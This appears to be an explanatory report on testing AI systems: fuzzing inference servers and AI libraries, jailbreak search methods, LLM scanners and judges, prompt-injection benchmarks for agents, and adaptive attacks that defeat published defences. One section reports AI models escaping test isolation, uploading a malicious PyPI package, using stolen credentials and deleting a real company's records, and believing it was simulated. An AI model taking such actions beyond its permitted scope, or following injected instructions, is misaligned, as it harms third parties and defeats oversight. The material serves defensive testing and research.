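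LMCache, an add-on that lets servers such as vLLM reuse earlier computations, had a simpler flaw. Its standalone version accepted network messages without a login and decoded some of them with pickle, a Python format that can carry code. Any code in those messages ran before LMCache checked the message type. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that no fixed version existed when the security company JFrog disclosed the flaw in October. By default, LMCache accepts messages only from its own machine, but the project's example for Kubernetes accepts them on every network interface, so testing only the default settings would not reveal the exposure.

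Two more flaws followed that autumn. Nvidia's NeMo Agent Toolkit, used to build AI agents, lacked a login check, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのAIエージェント開発支援ツールに深刻な脆弱性* (2026). The other flaw was in llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on one's own hardware. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, traces it to an optional component that spreads a model across several machines. The component skipped a safety check if a request contained an empty tensor (tensors are the arrays of numbers that AI programs compute on).

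| Software, 2026 | Cause | Possible result | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, February | Address in an error message, overflow in an image decoder | Attacker runs code | 9.8 | Version 0.14.1 |
| LMCache, October | Decoding untrusted messages with pickle | Attacker runs code | 9.8 | No fix at disclosure |
| NeMo Agent Toolkit, October | Missing login check | Attacker runs code, steals or alters data | 10.0 | Version 1.9.0 |
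| llama.cpp, November | No bounds check for empty tensors | Attacker crashes the server or runs code | 9.8 | Build b12658 |

GPU drivers have many flaws too. On September 30, 2026, Nvidia disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display driver and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). In December, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud said attackers had used Nvidia driver flaws to break into containers and a hypervisor and install malware. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) notes that NHN has not named the flaws or confirmed any theft of personal data. The law firms' assistant would depend on the same kind of driver.

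### What kinds of bugs inference servers have

Published vulnerabilities are a small and unusual sample of all bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined 929 bugs in five engines, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Most were ordinary faults rather than security holes, and they had 28 types of root cause. Different teams wrote the engines, but the patterns of bugs were broadly similar, so a test that finds a bug in one engine is worth trying on the others.

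In its summary of the study, *Beyond Microservices* (2026) notes that more than 35% of the bugs made the server hang or return a wrong answer rather than crash. It also cites an analysis of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, in which about 40% of bugs came from code that used another component's functions incorrectly. Existing tests had missed most of the bugs, often because they lacked a suitable case.

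### How fuzzing works

A developer who writes tests by hand can only include cases they have thought of. A fuzzer generates cases automatically. It could find the llama.cpp flaw with empty tensors in five steps:

1. **Seed input.** The tester supplies a valid request that copies a small tensor.
2. **Mutation.** The fuzzer makes thousands of copies of the request with small random changes. In one copy, the number of elements becomes zero.
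3. **Coverage feedback.** The fuzzer records which parts of the program each request runs. The zero sends the program down a path that skips the bounds check. No earlier request took this path, so the fuzzer keeps the request and mutates it further.
4. **Crash.** A later mutation also changes the destination of the copy. The program writes outside its memory and crashes.
5. **Minimisation.** The fuzzer removes parts of the request and tries again, until it has the smallest request that still causes the crash. A developer can then see that the zero and the bad destination matter.

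Coverage feedback greatly reduces the number of guesses a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte marker, and checks the marker one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes about 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average. A fuzzer with coverage feedback can detect when the first byte is right, because the program goes on to check the second. It can therefore find the bytes one at a time, in about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

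### Inputs that an AI library will accept

Random changes work less well on AI libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, because most of the resulting programs are invalid. For example, a program can multiply two matrices only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. A fuzzer that picks both numbers at random from 1 to 64 gets a match about once in 64 attempts. In a program with five independent multiplications, all five match about once in a billion (64⁵) attempts. The library rejects the other programs before they reach the complicated code underneath.

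Fuzzers therefore need to know the rules. For a convolution, an operation common in image models, the output size along one dimension is

output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − kernel) / stride⌋ + 1

where the kernel is the window that moves over the input, the stride is the distance it moves each time, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With an input of 8, no padding and a stride of 1, a kernel of 8 gives an output of 1, while a kernel of 9 doesn't fit. The kernel of 8 is a good test because errors often occur at the edge of what a program allows. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) uses constraints of this kind to generate such edge cases. Its fuzzer found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them memory errors that gave no visible sign.

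Earlier fuzzers produced valid programs in other ways. FreeFuzz collected working calls from documentation, library tests and published models, then varied their arguments. NNSmith used a constraint solver to build whole models for testing compilers, and TitanFuzz used a language model to write the test programs.

### Deciding that an output is wrong

Testers can easily see when software crashes, but a wrong number looks the same as a correct one. To catch these errors, they need a test oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether an output is wrong.

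Sanitizers are test oracles for memory errors. AddressSanitizer, for example, surrounds each piece of memory with forbidden zones and checks every access while the program runs. If a program reads one number past the end of an array, the sanitizer stops it and reports the line of code. Without the sanitizer, the program might carry on with whatever value it found there. The checks slow the program considerably, so developers normally use them only in testing.

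To find wrong results, a tester can run the same calculation on a CPU and a GPU, in two libraries, or with and without a compiler, and compare the outputs. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025) lists early tools of this type, such as CRADLE, which compares back ends (the software that carries out a model's operations). Another tool, EAGLE, runs different programs that should give the same answer.

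Correct back ends can also disagree, because computers round numbers. Suppose a CPU and a GPU both add 2048, 1 and 1 in the 16-bit format described earlier, which can represent only even numbers between 2048 and 4096. If the CPU adds the numbers from left to right, it rounds 2049 down to 2048 twice and returns 2048. If the GPU adds the two 1s first, it returns 2050.

- The CPU adds from left to right. 2048 + 1 = 2049, which rounds to 2048. Adding the last 1 gives 2048 again.
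- The GPU adds the small numbers first. 1 + 1 = 2, and 2048 + 2 = 2050.

Neither has a bug, so the test has to allow a small difference. A common rule accepts results a and b if

|a − b| ≤ A + R × |b|

Here R is a relative tolerance, and A is an absolute tolerance that matters when the results are close to zero.

Rounding theory gives an upper limit on the difference. A program that adds n numbers has an error of at most (n − 1) × u × S, where S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values and u is the largest relative error from one rounding, 1/2048 in this format. In the example, the limit is 2 × 2050/2048, or about 2, for each back end, so two correct answers can differ by up to about 4. With 1,000 numbers, they could differ by up to 2 × 999/2048 × S, or about 98% of S, and a test that allowed that much difference would miss almost any bug.

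Rounding errors partly cancel in practice, so testers choose smaller tolerances based on how much correct versions usually differ. By default, PyTorch's testing function uses R = 0.001 and A = 0.00001 for this format. That allows a difference of up to 2.05 in the example, so the two results pass.

The tolerance can also hide a bug. If the CPU code wrongly skips the last number, it still returns 2048 and the test passes. Adding 1, 1 and 1 would expose the bug, because the format can represent 2 and 3 exactly and the difference is far above the tolerance. Testers can also repeat the calculation with 64-bit numbers to get a nearly exact answer, which helps them identify the back end that is wrong.

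Training needs one more check. It relies on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. A tester can estimate a gradient by running the function twice, at points a small distance h on either side of x:

gradient ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

For f(x) = x² at x = 3 with h = 0.001, the estimated gradient is (9.006001 − 8.994001) / 0.002 = 6. If the library returns 3, its gradient code has a bug. The tester has to choose h carefully, because a large h makes the estimate inaccurate for most functions and a tiny one magnifies rounding errors.

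### Results from recent fuzzers

The compiler rewrites a model's operations to make them faster, so it is a good place to look for numerical errors. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) presents FUEL, a tool that uses a language model to write test programs, guided by the results of earlier tests. In one case, PyTorch's compiler combined three operations and treated a value as positive when it could also be zero, so the compiled program returned a wrong result without warning. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority and fixed it.

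*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) tested whether coverage feedback, which has long been standard for other software, also works for AI libraries. Its tool, FlashFuzz, covered two to three times as much code as three earlier fuzzers. On PyTorch, it found 17 more distinct crashes than TitanFuzz and missed only one crash that TitanFuzz found.

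Comparing CPU and GPU results may miss most of the remaining silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes TransFuzz, which takes the pattern of a known bug and uses a language model to look for the same mistake in similar functions. It found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, and comparing CPU and GPU results could not detect 96% of them, probably because both devices share much of the library's code, so the same mistake gives the same wrong answer on both. TransFuzz instead writes a specific oracle for each bug pattern. About three-quarters of these silent bugs had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

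| Fuzzer | Libraries | New bugs | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUEL | PyTorch | 98 | 87 confirmed, 53 of them fixed, 5 rejected |
| FlashFuzz | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 42 | 8 fixed |
| TransFuzz | PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore | 79 | 12 with CVE numbers |
| GPU-Fuzz | PyTorch, TensorFlow, PaddlePaddle | 13 | Several acknowledged |

The bug totals aren't a reliable way to rank the tools, because the teams counted different kinds of bugs and ran their fuzzers for different lengths of time. The share of reported bugs that developers confirm is more informative. Developers confirmed 87 of FUEL's 98, which suggests few false alarms, though not every confirmed bug is a security risk.

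### GPU programs, drivers and servers

Custom GPU programs often make a model faster, but they are hard to fuzz. According to Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026) in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, earlier tools tested each GPU routine separately and fed it inputs the full program would never send, causing false alarms. They also had no coverage feedback from the GPU, and tools for measuring coverage conflicted with those for detecting memory errors. Nvidia's cuFuzz runs the whole program and combines coverage from the CPU and the GPU.

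*CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and Han, 2026), a Georgia Tech project with almost the same name, takes another approach. It translates GPU programs into CPU programs so that they can use AddressSanitizer. A GPU program may run thousands of nearly identical threads, which would be very slow on a CPU, so CuFuzz runs only representative ones. This made testing 32 times as fast on average. The team found 122 vulnerabilities in widely used benchmark programs. But the translated programs never run on a GPU, so this method cannot find faults in the GPU driver.

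Driver flaws are especially dangerous because a driver's kernel code shares memory with the rest of the Linux kernel. Syzkaller, a fuzzer that generates sequences of requests to the kernel, has found more than 7,500 vulnerabilities, according to *SyzParam* (2025). SyzParam extends this approach by also changing drivers' runtime settings. A changed setting carries over into later tests, which makes crashes harder to reproduce, so SyzParam fuzzes in two stages.

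Large parts of GPU drivers are closed source, but a tester can judge them by their output. GraphicsFuzz takes a graphics program, adds code that should not alter the picture it draws, and checks whether the picture changes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the tool found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver its developers tried. A bug on one Samsung phone let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs. Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018 and turned the bugs the tool had found into permanent tests. Drivers must pass these tests to be certified for Vulkan, a graphics and computing standard, so a later driver that brings back the same bug cannot be certified.

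Researchers also fuzz complete inference servers, as *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes. Some flaws in these servers appear only when components work together. Before version 0.30.0, for example, one malformed value could crash vLLM only when vLLM was connected to LMCache's standalone server, so fuzzing vLLM alone would not have found the flaw.

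Wrong answers are also difficult to detect in a server. A tester could turn off random sampling, send the same prompt alone and in a full batch, and check that the probabilities of each word match within a tolerance. This is fairer than requiring identical text, because a different batch size can change the order of additions, and the tiny rounding difference may change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

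Some flaws depend on timing. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, reported ten flaws in llama.cpp. One could occur when an idle server unloaded its model to save memory while another part of the program was still using the model's vocabulary. They found it by reading the code and working out what would happen if two operations overlapped. A fuzzer might run for a long time without triggering that overlap. Five of the ten had no patch on June 1, 2026, and Tokarev and Itach published their own patches.

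### AI systems that find flaws

Language models can now do some of this reading. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, calls it the largest competition of its kind. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real software for the final in August 2025.

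The seven teams' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Planting flaws lets researchers measure what the systems missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software, but a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. The systems also found 18 real flaws during the final, and the teams had found another 83 in more than 30 projects by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

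Google's Big Sleep had already shown that an AI system could find flaws in heavily tested code. *The 'Mythos Moment'* describes the flaws Big Sleep found in November 2024 and July 2025 in SQLite, a database engine built into a vast number of devices. The startup AISLE later found 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL.

The number of vulnerabilities found with AI grew sharply in 2026. Mozilla fixed 271 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. According to Mozilla's announcement, reproduced in LWN's *Firefox*, the model can find bugs that fuzzers miss because it reasons through the source code. Anthropic reports that the oldest bug the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

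OpenAI says its tool Codex Security, first called Aardvark, reads a project's code, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, and proposes a patch for a person to review. Trying to trigger the flaw removes many false alarms, because a failed attempt suggests that the code may be safe. In 30 days, the tool scanned 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is about one critical finding per 1,500 changes. OpenAI says the false-positive rate fell by more than half during the trial.

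### False alarms and slow patches

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on what happens after an AI system reports a flaw. By November 2, 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real, according to Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals when the dashboard opened:

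| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

A false-alarm rate of about 6% would be excellent, but the figure has caveats. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else has already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because no attacker could normally reach the code. It also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside review. Some totals fell in November because many reports duplicated Anthropic's other findings, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains.

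Maintainers rate the findings as less severe than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The outside firms agreed with Claude's exact rating 88% of the time, but maintainers know better whether an attacker can reach a particular piece of code. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used download tool, where three of the five reported findings were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

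Repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies that scan their own code patch faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. They patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Anthropic's Claude Security. Much of the software that the law firms' assistant runs on is open source, so the assistant's vendor may have to write some patches itself or help the maintainers.

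There is less evidence on AI software itself. The flaws Anthropic has published by CVE number include some in the Linux kernel, runc (which starts containers) and Firecracker (which runs small virtual machines). An AI service may depend on all three, but the list includes no flaws in inference servers. The best evidence for AI libraries comes from FUEL and TransFuzz, which both use language models. Google's Gemini helped find five accepted problems in Intel's TDX firmware.

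### Tests that reached real systems

A model that can find and exploit flaws is also dangerous to test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had attacked real organisations too.

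In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, which involved seven test runs. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

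In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copying user data and deleting records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real.

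Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model usually continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. One type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

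The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It has since hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. Isolation does not help when a test needs the internet. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before starting the model in a test that should be offline, a tester can check the machine's isolation by trying to reach an outside address from it. The misconfigured machines would have failed this check.

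## Testing the model and the agents built on it

When a fuzzer crashes an inference server, the developers can find the faulty line of code and correct it. A bad answer from a model can't be traced to a single line, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights. Developers usually respond by training the model further, adding a filter or changing its instructions. Any of these may work on the inputs the testers found but fail on similar ones, and further training can also make previously correct answers wrong.

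The tester also has no complete specification to compare the model with. Nobody can list the correct answer to every question a lawyer might ask about a contract, and what counts as a failure differs between products. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, argue that an attack exists only relative to a policy, because someone has to state what an application should do before anyone can subvert it. The law firms' assistant should show a contract clause to the lawyer who uploaded it, but emailing the same clause to a stranger is a breach.

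Outputs also vary between runs because a server normally picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, so testers report an attack success rate, which is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

### Adversarial inputs

Researchers first studied this kind of failure in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

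maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the largest change allowed. In a common version, no pixel may change by more than ε.

Random testing can miss a weakness that an attacker who knows the model's weights finds immediately. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, which a person would barely notice, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which may be enough to change the answer. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically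 move by only about 0.02.

CleverHans, released in 2016, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, released in 2018, are software libraries of adversarial attacks. According to Derczynski and colleagues, people testing language models had no comparable library and had to rely on code published with individual papers.

Nobody can change a word by 0.02, so attacks on language models need a different search. One approach looks for extra text S that makes the model likely to begin its reply in a way the attacker has chosen, such as by agreeing to help. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the usual objective:

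minimise −Σ log p(yₜ | x, S, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the harmful request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the chosen opening. The search is slow. A well-known method called GCG takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens. The suffix is usually gibberish, which a filter can recognise.

An attacker can instead use a second language model to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. The second model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that this method needs no access to the target's weights and produces ordinary conversation.

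### Scanning a language model

A scanner runs many such attacks automatically. garak, an open-source scanner developed mainly at Nvidia, could test the law firms' assistant like this:

1. The tester connects garak to the target, which can be a bare model or the whole assistant behind its web interface.
2. The tester selects probes, each of which holds prompts aimed at one kind of failure.
3. Optional components called buffs vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.
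4. garak sends the prompts and records the replies.
5. Detectors score each reply, by searching for particular words or by using a trained classifier.
6. garak writes a report with the success rate of each probe and a log of every prompt and reply.

By late 2025 garak had 33 categories of probes, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). Some try to get the model to write malware or repeat its training data. Others hide instructions in an encoding or in characters that a user cannot see, or try to make the model send a conversation to an outside server. One checks whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist, since an attacker could register a package under that name and fill it with malicious code.

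In a typical result from AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resisted 253 of 256 attempts (98.8%) to hijack a long prompt. This score covers only one probe and one detector.

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four scanners at Fujitsu:

| Scanner | Developer | Attacks | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
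| garak | Nvidia | Mostly fixed prompts | Mostly word matching |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Written by a language model, over one or several turns | Language model |
| Giskard | Giskard | Fixed and model-written, adapted to a description of the application | Mostly language model |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | Requests that may lead to insecure or malicious code | Rules that recognise insecure code |

Researchers compared late-2024 versions of four testing tools by sending about 5,000 prompts to four language models and labelling more than 1,000 of the replies by hand. garak had the widest range of attacks and the most effective ones, but in its worst category it misjudged 37% of the successful attacks. PyRIT made the fewest errors. All four tools have since changed, so the ranking is out of date, but errors in judging remain a problem.

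### Errors in judging replies

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. A tester who knows both can correct a reported success rate:

true rate ≈ reported rate × precision / recall

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tests four judges on 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 97.4%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general chat model, had a precision of 94.0% but a recall of only 17.4%. If each judge reported a success rate of 10%, the true rate would be about 8.6% for the classifier and 54% for the chat model. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by precision alone, which removes false alarms but does not add back the attacks that the judge missed.

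Gao used small open models and did not tune their instructions, so a stronger judge would probably miss less. The three chat models also relied heavily on tone. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal before a harmful reply, the models changed their verdict to harmless in 39–88% of cases.

More structured judges do better. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of labelled replies. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless replies.

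Those false alarms matter more as models get better at resisting attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, a judge would count 58 of every 1,000 failed attacks as successes. The rate should be lower for a model that gives mostly flat refusals, which are easy to classify, but it could still be much higher than the true success rate of attacks on a well-defended model. Precision also falls as real successes become rarer, so a tester cannot reuse the precision measured on a set where half the replies were harmful.

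*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results, with judges right only 51–59% of the time. Its labelled sample included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Mu's figures are a better guide to a judge's overall accuracy, while the lower figures apply to the disputed replies that often determine a success rate.

An attack that tries many times can also appear to succeed because of the judge's mistakes. If a best-of-N attack collects 10,000 harmless replies to one request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will report about ten successes. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies before counting a request as a success. Taking a vote among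 judges helps less, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

### Prompt injection in agents

Agents are easier to judge in one respect, because a tester can check what they did. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. The environment gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising unread messages, and plants an attacker's instruction where outside text would normally appear. Fixed functions then check the result, such as whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks.

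To test the law firms' assistant, someone could hide an instruction in a contract telling it to email the client list to an outside address. They would then judge the result by checking the outbox for an email to that address, not by whether the assistant's written reply sounded cooperative.

The tester also has to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack. Suppose an undefended agent completes 80 of the 97 tasks and follows 30% of the planted instructions. A filter that deletes every sentence resembling an instruction might reduce the share of planted instructions followed to 2%, but also reduce the completed tasks to 50. It would delete legitimate instructions too, which are common in contracts and emails, such as a request to sign and return a form by Friday. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard*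 (2026), tests for this problem by including helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks.

Current models resist many known injections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer. Against most of the others, it was between 24% and 53%.

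Fable 5.1's results differed by use, which the average doesn't show. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools directly. The attackers had written their prompts for other models. Anthropic left out models targeted in recent competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't measure resistance to attacks tailored to Fable 5.1.

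OpenAI's models also resisted direct attacks, which come from the user, better than indirect ones, which are hidden in outside material. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). OpenAI generated direct attacks on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). These figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the attacks and tasks differ.

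### The statistics of attack success

A test with no successful attacks does not show that the success rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. The true success rate of such attempts could still be 3/200, or 1.5%. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

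Small rates add up when an attacker can try again. Over k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1.5%, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.985^50 = 53% of the time.

Published results show how far this formula holds. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic.

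| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula overestimates every result, and the error grows with the number of attempts. A likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% success rate after 100 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly succeed in the first half and always fail in the second, for an overall rate of about 50%.

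Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal improves with every attempt, and an injection that works once may work on many people. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it.

Repeating a test adds less information than running a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of the automatic safety checks in Anthropic's Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful injections. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. If repeated runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent attempts and the limit would be 4.2%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger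 then designed an attack for this system that worked about 60–80% of the time on a small sample. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, so neither ruled out this result.

### Attackers who adapt

The strongest evidence on tailored attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). In it, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The automated attacks repeated a loop in which a program proposes prompts, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best to write the next set.

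On the AgentDojo benchmark, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than the benchmark's fixed attacks. Two defences that change the agent's instructions let through as few as 1% of the fixed injections, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

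| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

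Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages, such as a company policy that required an extra step. A detector that catches these will also flag many genuine messages. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* likewise reports that adaptive attacks can reduce a detector's catch rate to almost zero, and that harmless prompts that sound malicious cause false alarms.

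People were better attackers than the software. In 2025 results from a competition with more than 500 participants, people as a group broke every defence in a selected set of tests, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Models and automated attackers have both improved since then, but *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) still describes adaptive testing of defences for web agents as limited in scope. It also cites a study in which attackers got past all eight of the injection defences they tried.

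Combining defences should help if they fail on different attacks. Anthropic uses one layer to inspect what an agent reads and another to block dangerous actions. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, 0.25% would pass both. Nasr and colleagues got past several detectors used together, which suggests the detectors shared weaknesses. Anthropic's layers use different evidence, so their errors may overlap less, but testing this requires an attack designed to beat both.

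### The value of a clean scan

Nasr and colleagues argue that a company choosing a model should not treat a high scanner score as proof of security. They say a test can show that a defence is broken, but the most a defence can do is survive a serious attempt to break it. OpenAI takes a similar position on its alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

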